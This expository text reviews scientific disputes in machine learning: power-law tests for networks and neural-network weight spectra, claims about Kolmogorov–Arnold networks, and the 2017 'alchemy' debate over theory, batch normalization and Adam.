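If the number of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−α), then its logarithm is a linear function of log k. For years the usual test for a power law was to plot the data on logarithmic axes, fit a line and estimate α from its slope.

Distributions other than power laws also look straight on a log-log plot over the range people can measure. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, gets gradually steeper. If the standard deviation of that logarithm is 3, the slope changes by only 0.5, for example from −2.0 to −2.5, while the quantity grows a hundredfold. A little noise hides that bend. Ordinary line fitting also gives every point equal weight, although a point far out in the tail may represent only one or two nodes.

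Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and the physicist Mark Newman set out a better procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), which *SIAM Review* published in 2009. It estimates α by maximum likelihood, meaning the value that makes the observed data most probable. For n values above a cutoff x_min, the power law's probability density is

((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α).

Taking the logarithm of the product of these densities, and setting its derivative with respect to α to zero, gives

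α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min).

The standard error of the estimated exponent α is about (α − 1)/√n for n values. Suppose five values are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10 times the cutoff. Their logarithms sum to 4.97, so α = 1 + 5/4.97, or about 2.0, with a standard error of 0.45. The range within two standard errors is 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, 79% of all values would be more than ten times the cutoff, and at 2.9 only about 1% would. Dropping the largest of the five values raises the estimate to 2.5. Five values are too few for a precise estimate, and it takes about 100 to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

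The formula returns an α for any set of numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman therefore added a goodness-of-fit test. The analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted power law, and the p-value is the share that fit it worse than the real data do. A low p-value is evidence against the power law. A separate test compares the power law's fit with that of a log-normal or some other curve.

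### Are scale-free networks rare?

Anna Broido and Clauset applied these tests to nearly 1,000 networks in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), which *Nature Communications* published in 2019. *Adversarial Attacks to Scale-Free Networks* (2020) summarizes their scheme, which accepts a power law when the p-value is at least 0.1 and sorts the networks into six classes from "strongest" to "non-scale-free". Only 4% of the networks reached the strongest class. For 52% there was indirect evidence, meaning that no alternative fit clearly better than the power law, and 43% showed neither direct nor indirect evidence. The evidence was stronger for some biological and technological networks than for the rest.

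Physicists replied that the tests were too strict. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues allowed departures from the power law among nodes with few links, and found that scale-free networks were not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) used a method from the physics of phase transitions. A finite network can't have hubs of unlimited size, so even a perfect power law must break off at a point that depends on the network's size. The study sampled nodes at random to make smaller copies of each network and checked whether the break moved with size as theory predicts, which it did for many networks. The paper also argues that standard likelihood tests reject true power laws too often, because they treat each node's number of links as independent of its neighbors'.

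*Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) suggests another reason for strict tests to fail. Most network data cover only part of a larger network, and according to a 2005 result, part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free, except far out in the tail.

These results are compatible because exact power laws above some cutoff are rare, while approximate ones in the far tail are common. Altmann, a physicist by background, attributes the persistence of such disputes more to differences in method and interpretation than to new data. He also points out that large datasets make almost any deviation statistically significant. But the looser definition makes claims only about the far tail, and these are hard to refute when the data contain only a few large hubs. Even a perfect power law would not show that preferential attachment produced it.

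### Power laws inside a neural network

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Charles Martin, a consultant in San Francisco, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, applied this kind of analysis to trained networks. Each layer's weights form a matrix W, with a row for each unit on one side of the layer and a column for each unit on the other. Martin and Mahoney computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Each eigenvalue is the square of the factor by which the layer stretches signals along one direction, so large eigenvalues correspond to directions the layer amplifies.

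Random matrix theory supplies the baseline. If the entries of an m × n matrix are independent random numbers with variance 1/n, and n is at least m, the m eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. In a large matrix nearly all of them lie between

(1 − √(m/n))² and (1 + √(m/n))².

For a square matrix the range is 0 to 4. Eigenvalues well above the upper edge are a sign that training has put structure into the weights.

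*Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), a shorter version of the work, sorts the outcomes into "5+1 phases". In the first, the eigenvalues match the random baseline. Over the next phases, a few eigenvalues move past the edge of that baseline, then form separate spikes, and then the random bulk decays. In the heavy-tailed phase, eigenvalues become steadily rarer as they get larger, with no edge. The extra phase is a collapse in which many eigenvalues drop to zero.

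In small, older networks, Martin and Mahoney found that the eigenvalues of the weight matrices formed a random bulk with spikes, much as if training had added a simple signal to noise. In large modern networks, the eigenvalue distributions looked heavy-tailed. They compared these networks to strongly correlated disordered systems in physics, which have correlations at every scale and no clear separation between signal and noise. Physicists model such systems with random matrices whose entries follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney proposed that training restrains a large network in a similar way, without an added penalty on complicated solutions, and called this heavy-tailed self-regularization.

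Their main experiment varied the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. As they reduced it from 500 to 2 in a small image classifier, the eigenvalues went from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose. This agrees with their account but does not show that one change caused the other, since the batch size could have affected each separately.

A small exponent α means a heavy tail, and Martin and Mahoney argued that α tracks how well trained a layer is. They expect α to be between about 2 and 6 in good layers, below 2 in overfitted layers and above 6 in undertrained ones. Their free program, WeightWatcher, computes α from the weights alone, so if they are right, a user could judge a downloaded model without training or test data.

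### Publication

None of this work proved that trained networks must have power-law eigenvalues, and the shorter paper, *Traditional and Heavy Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Mahoney and Martin, 2019), offers the general claim as speculation. Reviewers still accepted it, and Mahoney and Martin presented it at ICML, where their slides listed "VC theory versus Statistical Mechanics theory?" among the motivations. (VC theory is the main source of worst-case bounds.) They submitted the long version to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in April 2020, and the journal published the 73-page paper in June 2021, with Ohad Shamir, who works on learning theory, as editor.

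Martin, Mahoney and Tongsu Peng published a test of the practical claim in *Nature Communications* the same year. They compared measures of the weights in hundreds of public models with the models' published accuracies. Measures of the weights' size ranked well-trained models reasonably well but often failed to identify badly trained ones. Measures based on the power law did better at both. The study tested for associations across models that other people had trained, so its results bear on prediction but not on cause.

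Martin and Mahoney themselves found a limit to the association. In another 2021 paper, they analyzed models from a contest on predicting test accuracy and found that α worked well among models of the same depth but could fail when they pooled models of different depths. α is therefore a weak basis for comparing two downloaded models of different designs.

### Do the eigenvalues follow a power law?

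The physicists Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow did the closest check of the power law itself, examining trained networks in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (*Physical Review E*, 2022). They worked with singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues and follow a power law exactly when the eigenvalues do.

They used the Hill estimator, which applies the maximum-likelihood formula to the k largest values, and they varied k. For a true power law, the estimate should settle at a single value as k changes. In one case it was about one for intermediate singular values and about two for the largest, so no single exponent described the tail. Their goodness-of-fit tests agreed with the Hill estimates. Overall, they found no evidence that power-law tails are typical of trained networks, and concluded that the fitted exponent is only a "heuristic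 tool" for telling spectra apart.

Broido and Clauset had made the same objection about networks. A distribution can have a heavy tail without following a power law, as the log-normal does. In that case, α could still usefully summarize how heavy the tail is, much as a fitted slope can summarize a curve that isn't straight. But the analogy with strongly correlated matter would lose much of its support, because it rested on the power law.

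Small samples make the fits even less reliable. A layer with 100 eigenvalues may have 20 in its tail, and an estimated α of 3 would then have a standard error of about 0.45. That figure is approximate, because the formula assumes independent values and the eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent.

### Bias from the shape of the matrix

The Marchenko–Pastur range depends on the shape of the matrix, which has nothing to do with training. It is 0.31 to 2.08 for a 512 × 100 layer and 0 to 4 for a square one. Applied to the upper half of the eigenvalues, the Hill estimator gives α ≈ 2.1 for a large untrained square matrix and α ≈ 3.8 for an untrained matrix with the proportions of 512 × 100. Both values fall inside the supposedly good range, and the second matrix looks less well trained than the first, though neither has been trained.

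Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found the same problem in whole networks. In image classifiers with random weights, the standard method gave some layers a much higher α than others. They instead cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed shape and estimated α from the blocks' pooled eigenvalues. This gave the untrained layers nearly equal values.

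They also tested whether the corrected α was more useful. One existing method prunes a language model by removing most of its weights to save memory, and it removes more from layers with a high α. When 80% of the weights were removed from Meta's LLaMA-7B, the correction lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4. The gains were much smaller in training image classifiers, where α is used to set the learning rate of each layer. For one network, average accuracy rose from 79.03% to 79.35%.

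The pruning gain should be discounted somewhat, because the intact LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of about 6, so both pruned versions are badly damaged. The 79.4 figure was also the best of 16 combinations of block size and number of blocks, and two of the four results with the smallest blocks were slightly worse than with no correction. Hu and colleagues are also not wholly independent of the theory, since the last author, Yaoqing Yang, has published with both Martin and Mahoney. Still, most comparisons favor the correction, and it is hard to see why correcting α would help if α carried no information about the layers.

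### Changing the layers directly

Finding out whether α matters for performance requires changing α and seeing what happens to the network. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) did this in several ways in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* and concluded that α has no real connection with performance.

Mason-Williams and colleagues begin with an exact argument against some measures related to α. In a two-layer ReLU network, one can multiply the first layer's weights by a positive number b and divide the second layer's by b without changing any output. This multiplies the eigenvalues of the first layer by b² and divides those of the second by b², so any measure based on their size can take almost any value in a given layer. The paper says that averaging over the two layers doesn't solve the problem. It does for the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, because one layer gains 2 log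 b and the other loses the same amount. The argument doesn't apply to α, which depends only on ratios of eigenvalues.

They studied α experimentally by training 100 small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks reached an average accuracy of 96.8%, and every layer had an average α between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. The researchers then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with the random weights that layer had before training or with newly drawn random weights.

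| Replacement for one layer | Effect on accuracy | Effect on α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own starting weights (layers 3 to 5) | Falls by 1.4 to 1.9 points | Scatters widely, often far above 6 |
| Fresh random weights (any layer) | Falls by about 87 points, to chance level | Scatters in much the same way |

A network could work well with a "bad" α in one layer, and some of the ruined networks still had an α near 5. In larger models, including GPT-2 and two image classifiers, the average rank correlation between a replaced layer's α and performance was between −0.13 and 0.01, where 0 means no relation.

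This is weaker evidence than it appears. The starting weights and the fresh weights come from the same distribution, so no statistic of that layer alone could reliably tell them apart. The design would therefore produce a near-zero correlation for any measure that ignores the other layers and the data. A defender of α could also argue that a high value for a replaced layer is correct, because the layer is untrained and the rest of the network copes without it. That defense doesn't explain the random layers with an α near 5. Mason-Williams and colleagues also drew 10,000 untrained layers of 512 × 512 and, with a cutoff set automatically by their software, found that a small but noticeable share had an α between 2 and 6. The upper-half rule would put nearly all such layers in that range, so how α classifies an untrained layer depends partly on the cutoff.

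Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems by changing α, the supposed cause, and leaving the rest of the setup alone. They fixed the singular values of every layer so that α stayed in a chosen range, and trained only the directions along which the layer stretches its input. Networks with α between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, and between 18 and 20 all reached similar accuracy, about 90% in the last case, so α did not need to be in the good range for a network to learn this task. The test used one small architecture on an easy problem, and the constraint itself lowered accuracy by several points.

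They offer a simpler explanation for why good models tend to have similar values of α. Networks that started with a higher α generally ended with a higher one, and the usual random starting weights happen to lead to values between 2 and 6. But networks that started with an α between 1 and 3 failed to learn at all, probably because a matrix with such a spectrum passes on little besides a few dominant directions. The results therefore don't support the strongest version of their conclusion, since extreme values can evidently matter even if values from 2 to 20 make no difference.

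### Other sources of heavy tails

Noise in training can produce heavy tails without any of the correlations that Martin and Mahoney had in mind. The simplest case is a model with one weight, w, trained by squared error on one random example at a time. If the best value is w* and the learning rate is η, then a step with input x changes the error w − w* to

(1 − ηx²) · (w − w*) + a random kick from label noise.

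Most inputs shrink the error, but an unusually large x multiplies it by a factor greater than 1 in absolute value, and several of those in a row can move the weight far from its correct value.

Repeated random multiplication of this kind gives a power law. If the factor has size A, the probability that the error exceeds a large value t falls as t^(−s), where s is the positive number at which the average of Aˢ equals 1. If the error doubles in one step out of five and halves in the rest, then s = 2, since (1/5) · 4 + (4/5) · (1/4) = 1. If it doubles in one step out of three instead, s drops to 1 and the tail is much heavier. A larger batch averages over more examples, so the factor varies less and the tail is lighter.

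Mert Gürbüzbalaban, Umut Şimşekli and Lingjiong Zhu proved results of this type for linear regression in 2021, and Mahoney and Liam Hodgkinson studied random multiplication in more general training methods. Hu and colleagues cite both as theoretical support for heavy-tailed self-regularization. The support is indirect, because these theorems concern how far the weights move during training, while α describes the eigenvalues of a single finished matrix. Given these theorems, smaller batches in the batch-size experiment might instead have thickened the tail through noise and improved accuracy for some other reason.

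Mahoney has since looked for conditions that produce the tails. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), which he wrote with Hodgkinson and Zhichao Wang, proposes a family of random matrices whose eigenvalues have power-law tails. Several factors contribute to the tails in that family, including correlations in the data and the way training proceeds, so one can't identify the source from a measured α alone.

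In *SETOL* (2025), short for "semi-empirical theory of learning", Martin and Christopher Hinrichs use statistical mechanics and random matrix theory to try to derive α as a measure of layer quality, whereas the earlier work had fitted it to data. They test their assumptions on a small three-layer network and cite the critique by Thamm, Staats and Rosenow. Their theory also has to account for the digit-recognition networks that learned about equally well with α held near 5 and near 19.

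## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: disputes over novelty and fair comparison

In April 2024, a group made up mostly of physicists proposed the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The first author was Ziming Liu, who has since written essays on physics-style AI research, and the last was the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT. The group reported that small KANs were more accurate than much larger MLPs, and that a scientist could read a formula off a trained KAN. Critics objected that the idea was old and that the comparisons favored KANs.

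### Curves on the connections

Training an MLP adjusts the weights on its connections but not the activation function of its units. In a KAN, training adjusts a separate curve on each connection, and the units only add the results.

Addition is then the only step that combines two inputs, so it isn't obvious how such a network could multiply them. It can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4.

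A KAN can multiply x and y with two hidden units. The first adds x and y to get u = x + y. The connection from y to the second flips its sign, so that unit holds v = x − y. The connections to the output then apply the curves u²/4 and −v²/4, which add up to xy. For x = 3 and y = 5, the hidden units hold 8 and −2, and the output is 16 − 1 = 15. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on products, it learned a similar identity, 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). For division of positive numbers, it needed only one hidden unit, because x/y = exp(log x − log y).

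In the 1950s the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that something similar works for every continuous function of n variables on a bounded region:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p)),

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. The equality is exact, as *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) points out, and not merely a good approximation. Any continuous function of two variables therefore needs only five hidden units. The catch is that the one-variable functions can be extremely jagged, even fractal, and then no realistic amount of data would let a network learn them.

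### The smoothness assumption

Liu and colleagues dealt with the jaggedness by adding layers, and they expected most functions in science and daily life to have a smooth representation of this kind. They call this approach "close to the mindset of physicists", who care more about typical cases than worst cases. Their notion of a typical case is looser than the one in the first section, because they don't specify a distribution of functions that would define what is typical.

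Each curve in a KAN is a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Liu and colleagues proved that if the target function can be built from smooth functions arranged as in the network, then cubic splines with G pieces can approximate it with an error of at most C/G⁴. Doubling G cuts this bound sixteenfold, whatever the number of inputs. An ordinary grid with G intervals along each of n inputs has Gⁿ cells, far too many to compute with when n is 100. On one test function, exp(sin(πx) + y²), the measured error fell roughly as 1/G³, or eightfold per doubling. Liu and colleagues attribute the slower decline to a few points with unusually large errors, probably near the boundary.

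The constant C depends on the function and can grow with the number of inputs, a question they left for later. The bigger gap is that the proof assumes a smooth representation, which Kolmogorov and Arnold's theorem does not supply, so the name suggests a stronger guarantee than the trained networks have. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025) accordingly describe the design as inspired, not dictated, by the theorem.

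### The original evidence

| Task | KAN | MLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving a Poisson equation | Squared error 10⁻⁷ with about 100 parameters | Squared error 10⁻⁵ with about 10,000 parameters |
| Fitting 15 special functions, such as Bessel functions | Lower error at equal size | Higher error at equal size |
| Fitting 27 formulas from Feynman's physics textbooks | About the same on average | About the same on average |
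| Predicting a property of knots | 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters | 78.0% accuracy with about 300,000 parameters |

Liu and colleagues describe the KAN in the first row as 100 times more accurate. That is a ratio of squared errors, so the typical error was about ten times smaller. The equation's exact solution is sin(πx) · sin(πy²), and they concede that testing on a problem with such a short solution may be unfair to MLPs. They also report that KANs usually take ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters, which they consider an engineering problem.

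The knot result had the most striking difference in network size. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind trained an MLP to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that stays the same however the knot is deformed, from 17 other such quantities. Mathematicians used clues from the network to prove a new theorem. The KAN had a single hidden unit and 31 curves, and was slightly more accurate than DeepMind's network. But DeepMind had not been trying to build a small network. In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues added a note that an MLP with 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy, less than two percentage points below the KAN, which has more parameters.

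### Precursors and citations

Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued in 1989 that Kolmogorov's theorem was irrelevant to neural networks, for two reasons. The inner functions are far from smooth. The outer functions change with the target and have no fixed form, so a network would have to learn whole functions rather than a list of numbers. Věra Kůrková replied in 1991 that a network needs only an approximation, so smooth functions close to the jagged ones would be enough. Splines answer the second objection because a short list of numbers describes each curve. The first objection still applies to any target without a smooth representation.

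Other researchers had built networks on the theorem before 2024. Liu and colleagues cited six such attempts in an early version of their paper, from Ji-Nan Lin and Rolf Unbehauen in 1993 to a spline-based network called ExSpliNet in 2022. They said that most of this work had kept to the theorem's two layers, and claimed that their own contribution was to extend the networks to any width and depth, train them with modern methods and apply them to scientific problems. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) point to two more papers with related ideas, both published in 2021 by Andrew Polar and Michael Poluektov. The early version of Liu and colleagues' paper cites neither, although the title of one describes a deep learning algorithm for constructing the Kolmogorov–Arnold representation.

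Statisticians had already developed similar models. Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle introduced projection pursuit regression in 1981. It forms several weighted sums of the inputs, applies a learned curve to each and adds the results. The network above that multiplies x and y is a model of this kind with two terms. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani's generalized additive models, in use since the 1980s, apply a learned curve to each input, add the results and pass the total through one more function. The division network has this form, and so does most of the knot network, which is behind the most quoted result. The knot network adds up 17 learned curves and then applies a different learned function to that sum for each of its 14 possible answers.

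The early version cited neither the statisticians' models nor Girosi and Poggio's 1989 paper. But Liu and colleagues did acknowledge the objection. They wrote that the theorem had been "basically sentenced to death in machine learning", cited a 2020 article that Poggio co-wrote, and thanked him for discussions. The 2025 revision cites the 1989 paper and neural additive models, which use a small network to learn the curve for each input, but it still omits projection pursuit.

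There is also a question of whether a KAN is a different kind of network at all. Each spline is a weighted sum of fixed, bump-shaped functions B₁, B₂ and so on, so unit q in the next layer receives

Σ_p Σ_i c_{q,p,i} · Bᵢ(x_p),

where the c's are the trainable numbers. One gets the same result by replacing every input with a handful of fixed functions of it, and then applying an ordinary layer of weights. Yu and colleagues make essentially this point when they describe a KAN layer as an MLP layer that applies its nonlinear step first. Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that KANs have "no linear weights at all", but they also call them "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs".

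Later papers assign the credit differently. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) says Liu and colleagues were the first to propose KANs, while *RPN* (2024) says many earlier works had already built networks on the theorem. Both can be right, because the first claim is about the deep, trainable architecture and the second is about the general idea. By the first section's test for rediscovery, the 2024 networks are not the same model as Lin and Unbehauen's or the statisticians', but several of the small networks in the demonstrations are nearly the same. The complaint about missing citations is better founded, and the revision added only some of them.

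### Matching the budgets

Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs again, this time with equal budgets, measured either by the number of trainable parameters or by the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one example. Their paper introduced no new method and is the kind that the refutations track proposed in 2025 was meant to publish.

The choice makes a large difference. With cubic splines of five pieces, their formulas give 11 parameters and about 262 operations per connection in a KAN, compared with 1 parameter and 2 operations in an MLP. A KAN with the same number of parameters as an MLP therefore does roughly 12 times as much arithmetic, consistent with the tenfold slowdown Liu and colleagues had reported.

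| Tasks | Result with equal budgets |
| --- | --- |
| Standard machine learning datasets (8) | MLP better on six, KAN on one, one nearly equal |
| Images (8) | MLP better on all |
| Audio (2) | MLP better on both |
| Text (2) | MLP better on one; the other depends on the kind of budget |
| Formulas, equal parameters (8) | KAN better on seven |
| Formulas, equal operations (8) | KAN better on two, MLP on one, the rest about equal |

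The formulas came from the special functions on which Liu and colleagues had reported consistent wins for KANs. Yu and colleagues confirmed the advantage when they counted parameters, but most of it disappeared when they counted operations.

They then put learnable splines into an MLP. The modified MLP matched or beat the KAN on all eight formula tasks, but the splines helped little on two image datasets. They concluded that KANs owe their advantage to the splines and not to having a separate curve on every connection. Liu and colleagues had already tested networks with learnable curves on the units in an appendix, and judged them more accurate than MLPs but less accurate than KANs, and harder to read because of the remaining weights. The two groups disagree about accuracy, and only Liu and colleagues examined readability.

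The matched comparison has limits too. Yu and colleagues used splines with at most 20 pieces, whereas Liu and colleagues had used up to 200 on the same functions by refining the splines during training. KANs should do best at high precision, so the coarser splines may have hurt their results. Yu and colleagues also recorded the best test score reached at any point in training, which makes both kinds of network look better. They did repeat part of the study with Liu and colleagues' optimizer, and the same kinds of network performed better.

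The results conflicted most sharply on forgetting. A network that learns one task and then another usually gets worse at the first. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN on a curve with five peaks, one peak at a time, and the KAN retained all five while the MLP lost the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in three successive batches (0 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 9). With about 400,000 parameters each, the MLP ended with accuracies of 74%, 65% and 88% on the three batches, and the KAN with 0%, 0% and 95%.

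Both results make sense given how splines work. A training example changes only the pieces of each spline near its own input values. The five peaks lay in different places, so data for a new peak did not change the pieces fitted to earlier ones. Different digits use the same pixels over the same range of brightness, so training on later digits probably overwrote the pieces needed for earlier ones. Liu and colleagues had called their example extremely simple and warned that it was unclear whether the benefit would hold with many inputs.

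### Publication and later use

ICLR accepted the paper for its 2025 meeting. The preprint's abstract had opened by presenting KANs as a general alternative to MLPs. The conference version, also called *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), opened with the difficulty of extracting interpretable knowledge from black-box models in science. This narrower framing fits the evidence better, although nothing in the paper shows that critics or reviewers prompted the change.

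Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher test accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 structured datasets, nearly the reverse of Yu and colleagues' result on similar data. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports that MLPs were slightly but systematically better, although the best KAN was much smaller and faster to train.

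A physics benchmark suggests how such results can conflict. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) used networks to search for the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a field. The KAN reached an energy 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than an MLP with default settings. Against an MLP with a different activation function and a well-chosen learning rate, the gap shrank to less than 10⁻⁴, and the winner depended on whether training was limited by passes through the data or by time. Training time also depends on how well the code is written. A lead over an untuned MLP is therefore weak evidence for the KAN architecture. The paper still recommends KANs as the safer default for this problem, since they needed fewer parameters over most of the range it tested.

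Most uses of KANs are in science and engineering, where the target is often a smooth function of a few variables. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), KANs built into equation solvers are more accurate and converge faster than MLPs on a range of solid mechanics problems. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews applications to satellite traffic, the deformation of sand and the properties of electrolytes. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) applies KANs to pricing bonds that pay out after natural disasters. Many versions replace the original splines. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) lists Gaussian bumps, Chebyshev polynomials and Fourier series among the replacements, and notes that the choice affects how much computation is needed.

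Liu and colleagues had also suggested replacing the MLPs inside transformers, the networks behind language models. They left open whether the fast improvement with size would carry over to language, and Yu and colleagues' results on two text datasets give little reason to expect that it would.

### Reading a trained network

Most of these comparisons measured accuracy, size or speed. The claim that people can learn more from a KAN than from an MLP rests largely on the original demonstrations, in which Liu and colleagues already knew the answers.

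One demonstration concerned the conditions under which electrons in a material stop being able to move through it. For one model, theory puts the boundary at

αE + 2λ − 2 = 0,

where E is the electron's energy and α and λ describe the material. A hypothetical student named Alice trains a KAN, notices that most of its curves look straight or quadratic, and restricts them to those shapes. The program then returns

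1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0,

which classifies 99.0% of cases correctly, against 99.2% for the true formula. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could cross out the small terms and round the rest. Whether that works depends on how she scales the equation. If she divides so that λ has a coefficient of 2, the constant is −2.41 and rounds to the correct −2. If she divides so that αE has a coefficient of 1, the constant is −2.59 and rounds to −3.

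In the knot study, the more accurate formula was harder to read. The mathematicians working with DeepMind had found a short ratio of three quantities that predicts the signature with 83.1% accuracy. The best formula from a KAN reached 84.0%, but it consists of nested sines, tangents and exponentials. To get something close to the short ratio, Liu and colleagues had to tell the program to look for a ratio of polynomials. They also trained 200 KANs to look for any relation among the 18 quantities. They found three, all already known, and wrote that they had "not discovered anything new yet".

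Readability also varied from run to run. On the test function exp(sin(πx) + y²), which needs only three curves, an unlucky random start or a weak penalty on unused connections could leave extra ones. Sometimes the smallest network was harder to understand than a larger one. For the relativistic rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), Liu and colleagues had worked out a five-layer network by hand, but training found one with two layers. The smaller network in effect used rapidity, a rescaled speed that can simply be added. A physicist would recognize this, but most other people would probably see three unexplained curves.

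Liu and colleagues have since extended the method. *SW-KAN* describes their KAN 2.0, which has tools for finding conservation laws and units that multiply, so the network no longer has to compute products from squares. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) extends the electron problem to systems whose particles interact, using a network with four inputs and five hidden units. Physicists dispute whether the boundary exists in these systems, so there is no accepted answer to compare the network's formula with, and other physicists would have to test it with separate calculations or experiments.

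## The "alchemy" dispute: the complaint that machine learning lacks theory

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, told the NeurIPS audience that machine learning had become alchemy. He complained that people in the field had stopped asking why their methods worked. He was accepting an award that he and Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had won for a paper that had held up for ten years. The paper was about random features, the kind of model in which Belkin and colleagues later plotted double descent.

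Physicists had often been criticized for leaving out proofs. Rahimi and Recht, who both worked in machine learning, were complaining about methods that had no good explanation, even an unproved one.

### The talk and the replies

Rahimi acknowledged that alchemy had successes, such as metallurgy and glassmaking, and he thought an alchemical approach was good enough for photo-sharing services. But machine learning was moving into health care and elections. Synced (2017), a news site, quotes him asking for systems built on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

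One of his examples came from an engineer whose network stopped learning after another team changed how a software library rounded numbers. Its error rate went from under 25% to almost 100%. In another, gradient descent stalled on a tiny two-layer linear network that an older method trained easily. (Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.)

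Rahimi's best example was batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales each unit's summed inputs to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of examples. Its inventors said that it speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in each layer's inputs as earlier layers change. Rahimi wanted a definition of that phrase, evidence that the technique reduces the shift, and evidence that reducing it helps. More generally, he asked for simple experiments and theorems, and for fewer experiments aimed only at a better score.

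In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and three co-authors at MIT ran the experiment he wanted. They added random, constantly changing noise after each batch normalization step, which made the inputs to the next layer shift more than usual. The network still trained about as fast as it did without the noise, so the official explanation was probably wrong.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the day after the talk. According to Synced, he called the comparison with alchemy "insulting" and "wrong", and said it was dangerous to criticize a successful community only because theory had not caught up with practice. He argued that engineering usually precedes theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also blamed attitudes like Rahimi's for the years when most of the field ignored neural networks. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from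 his remark about people who stick to methods that theory covers.

The history supports LeCun, but he argues against a rule Rahimi had not proposed, that researchers should give up a method until a theorem covers it. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) makes the same criticism of LeCun, but agrees with him that tricks, experiments and theory each have a role in engineering.

Rahimi and Recht followed the speech with an addendum, and by May 2018 they were offering practical advice. Rahimi recommended ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes. He also wanted people to test a method under many settings and report all the results. Recht said the field should borrow from physics, where researchers often shrink a problem to a toy version. None of these practices requires a theorem, so the lack of a finished theory doesn't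 justify skipping them.

### When more mathematics means less rigor

Adding theorems to papers would not necessarily have satisfied Rahimi. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained of "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers rather than to clarify a claim. Lipton recalls that when he was a student, an experienced colleague advised him to put more equations in a paper. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not praising equations.

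Lipton and Steinhardt's clearest example is Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Adam keeps a running average of the square of each weight's recent gradients (the slopes of the error with respect to that weight) and divides each step by the square root of that average. The paper that introduced Adam included a theorem that it converges on convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, but the proof was wrong. They also considered the theorem perhaps unnecessary, because training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

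Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar published a counterexample in 2018. One version has a single weight, w, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is 3w in one round and −w in each of the next two, repeating every three rounds. The losses over a full cycle add up to w, so the best choice is w = −1.

- Ordinary gradient descent moves w down by 3 units, up by 1 and up by 1 again. The net movement is 1 unit down, which is correct.
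- Suppose Adam's running average gives 90% of its weight to the latest gradient. It then divides the three steps by about 2.9, 1.3 and 1.0, so w moves down by 1.05, up by 0.76 and up by 0.97. The net movement is 0.68 up, and w ends at +1, the worst possible value.

The one large gradient carries the important information, but Adam shrinks it the most. People normally average over many more steps, but Reddi and his co-authors showed that Adam fails on some convex problems even with the usual settings. Engineers kept using Adam.

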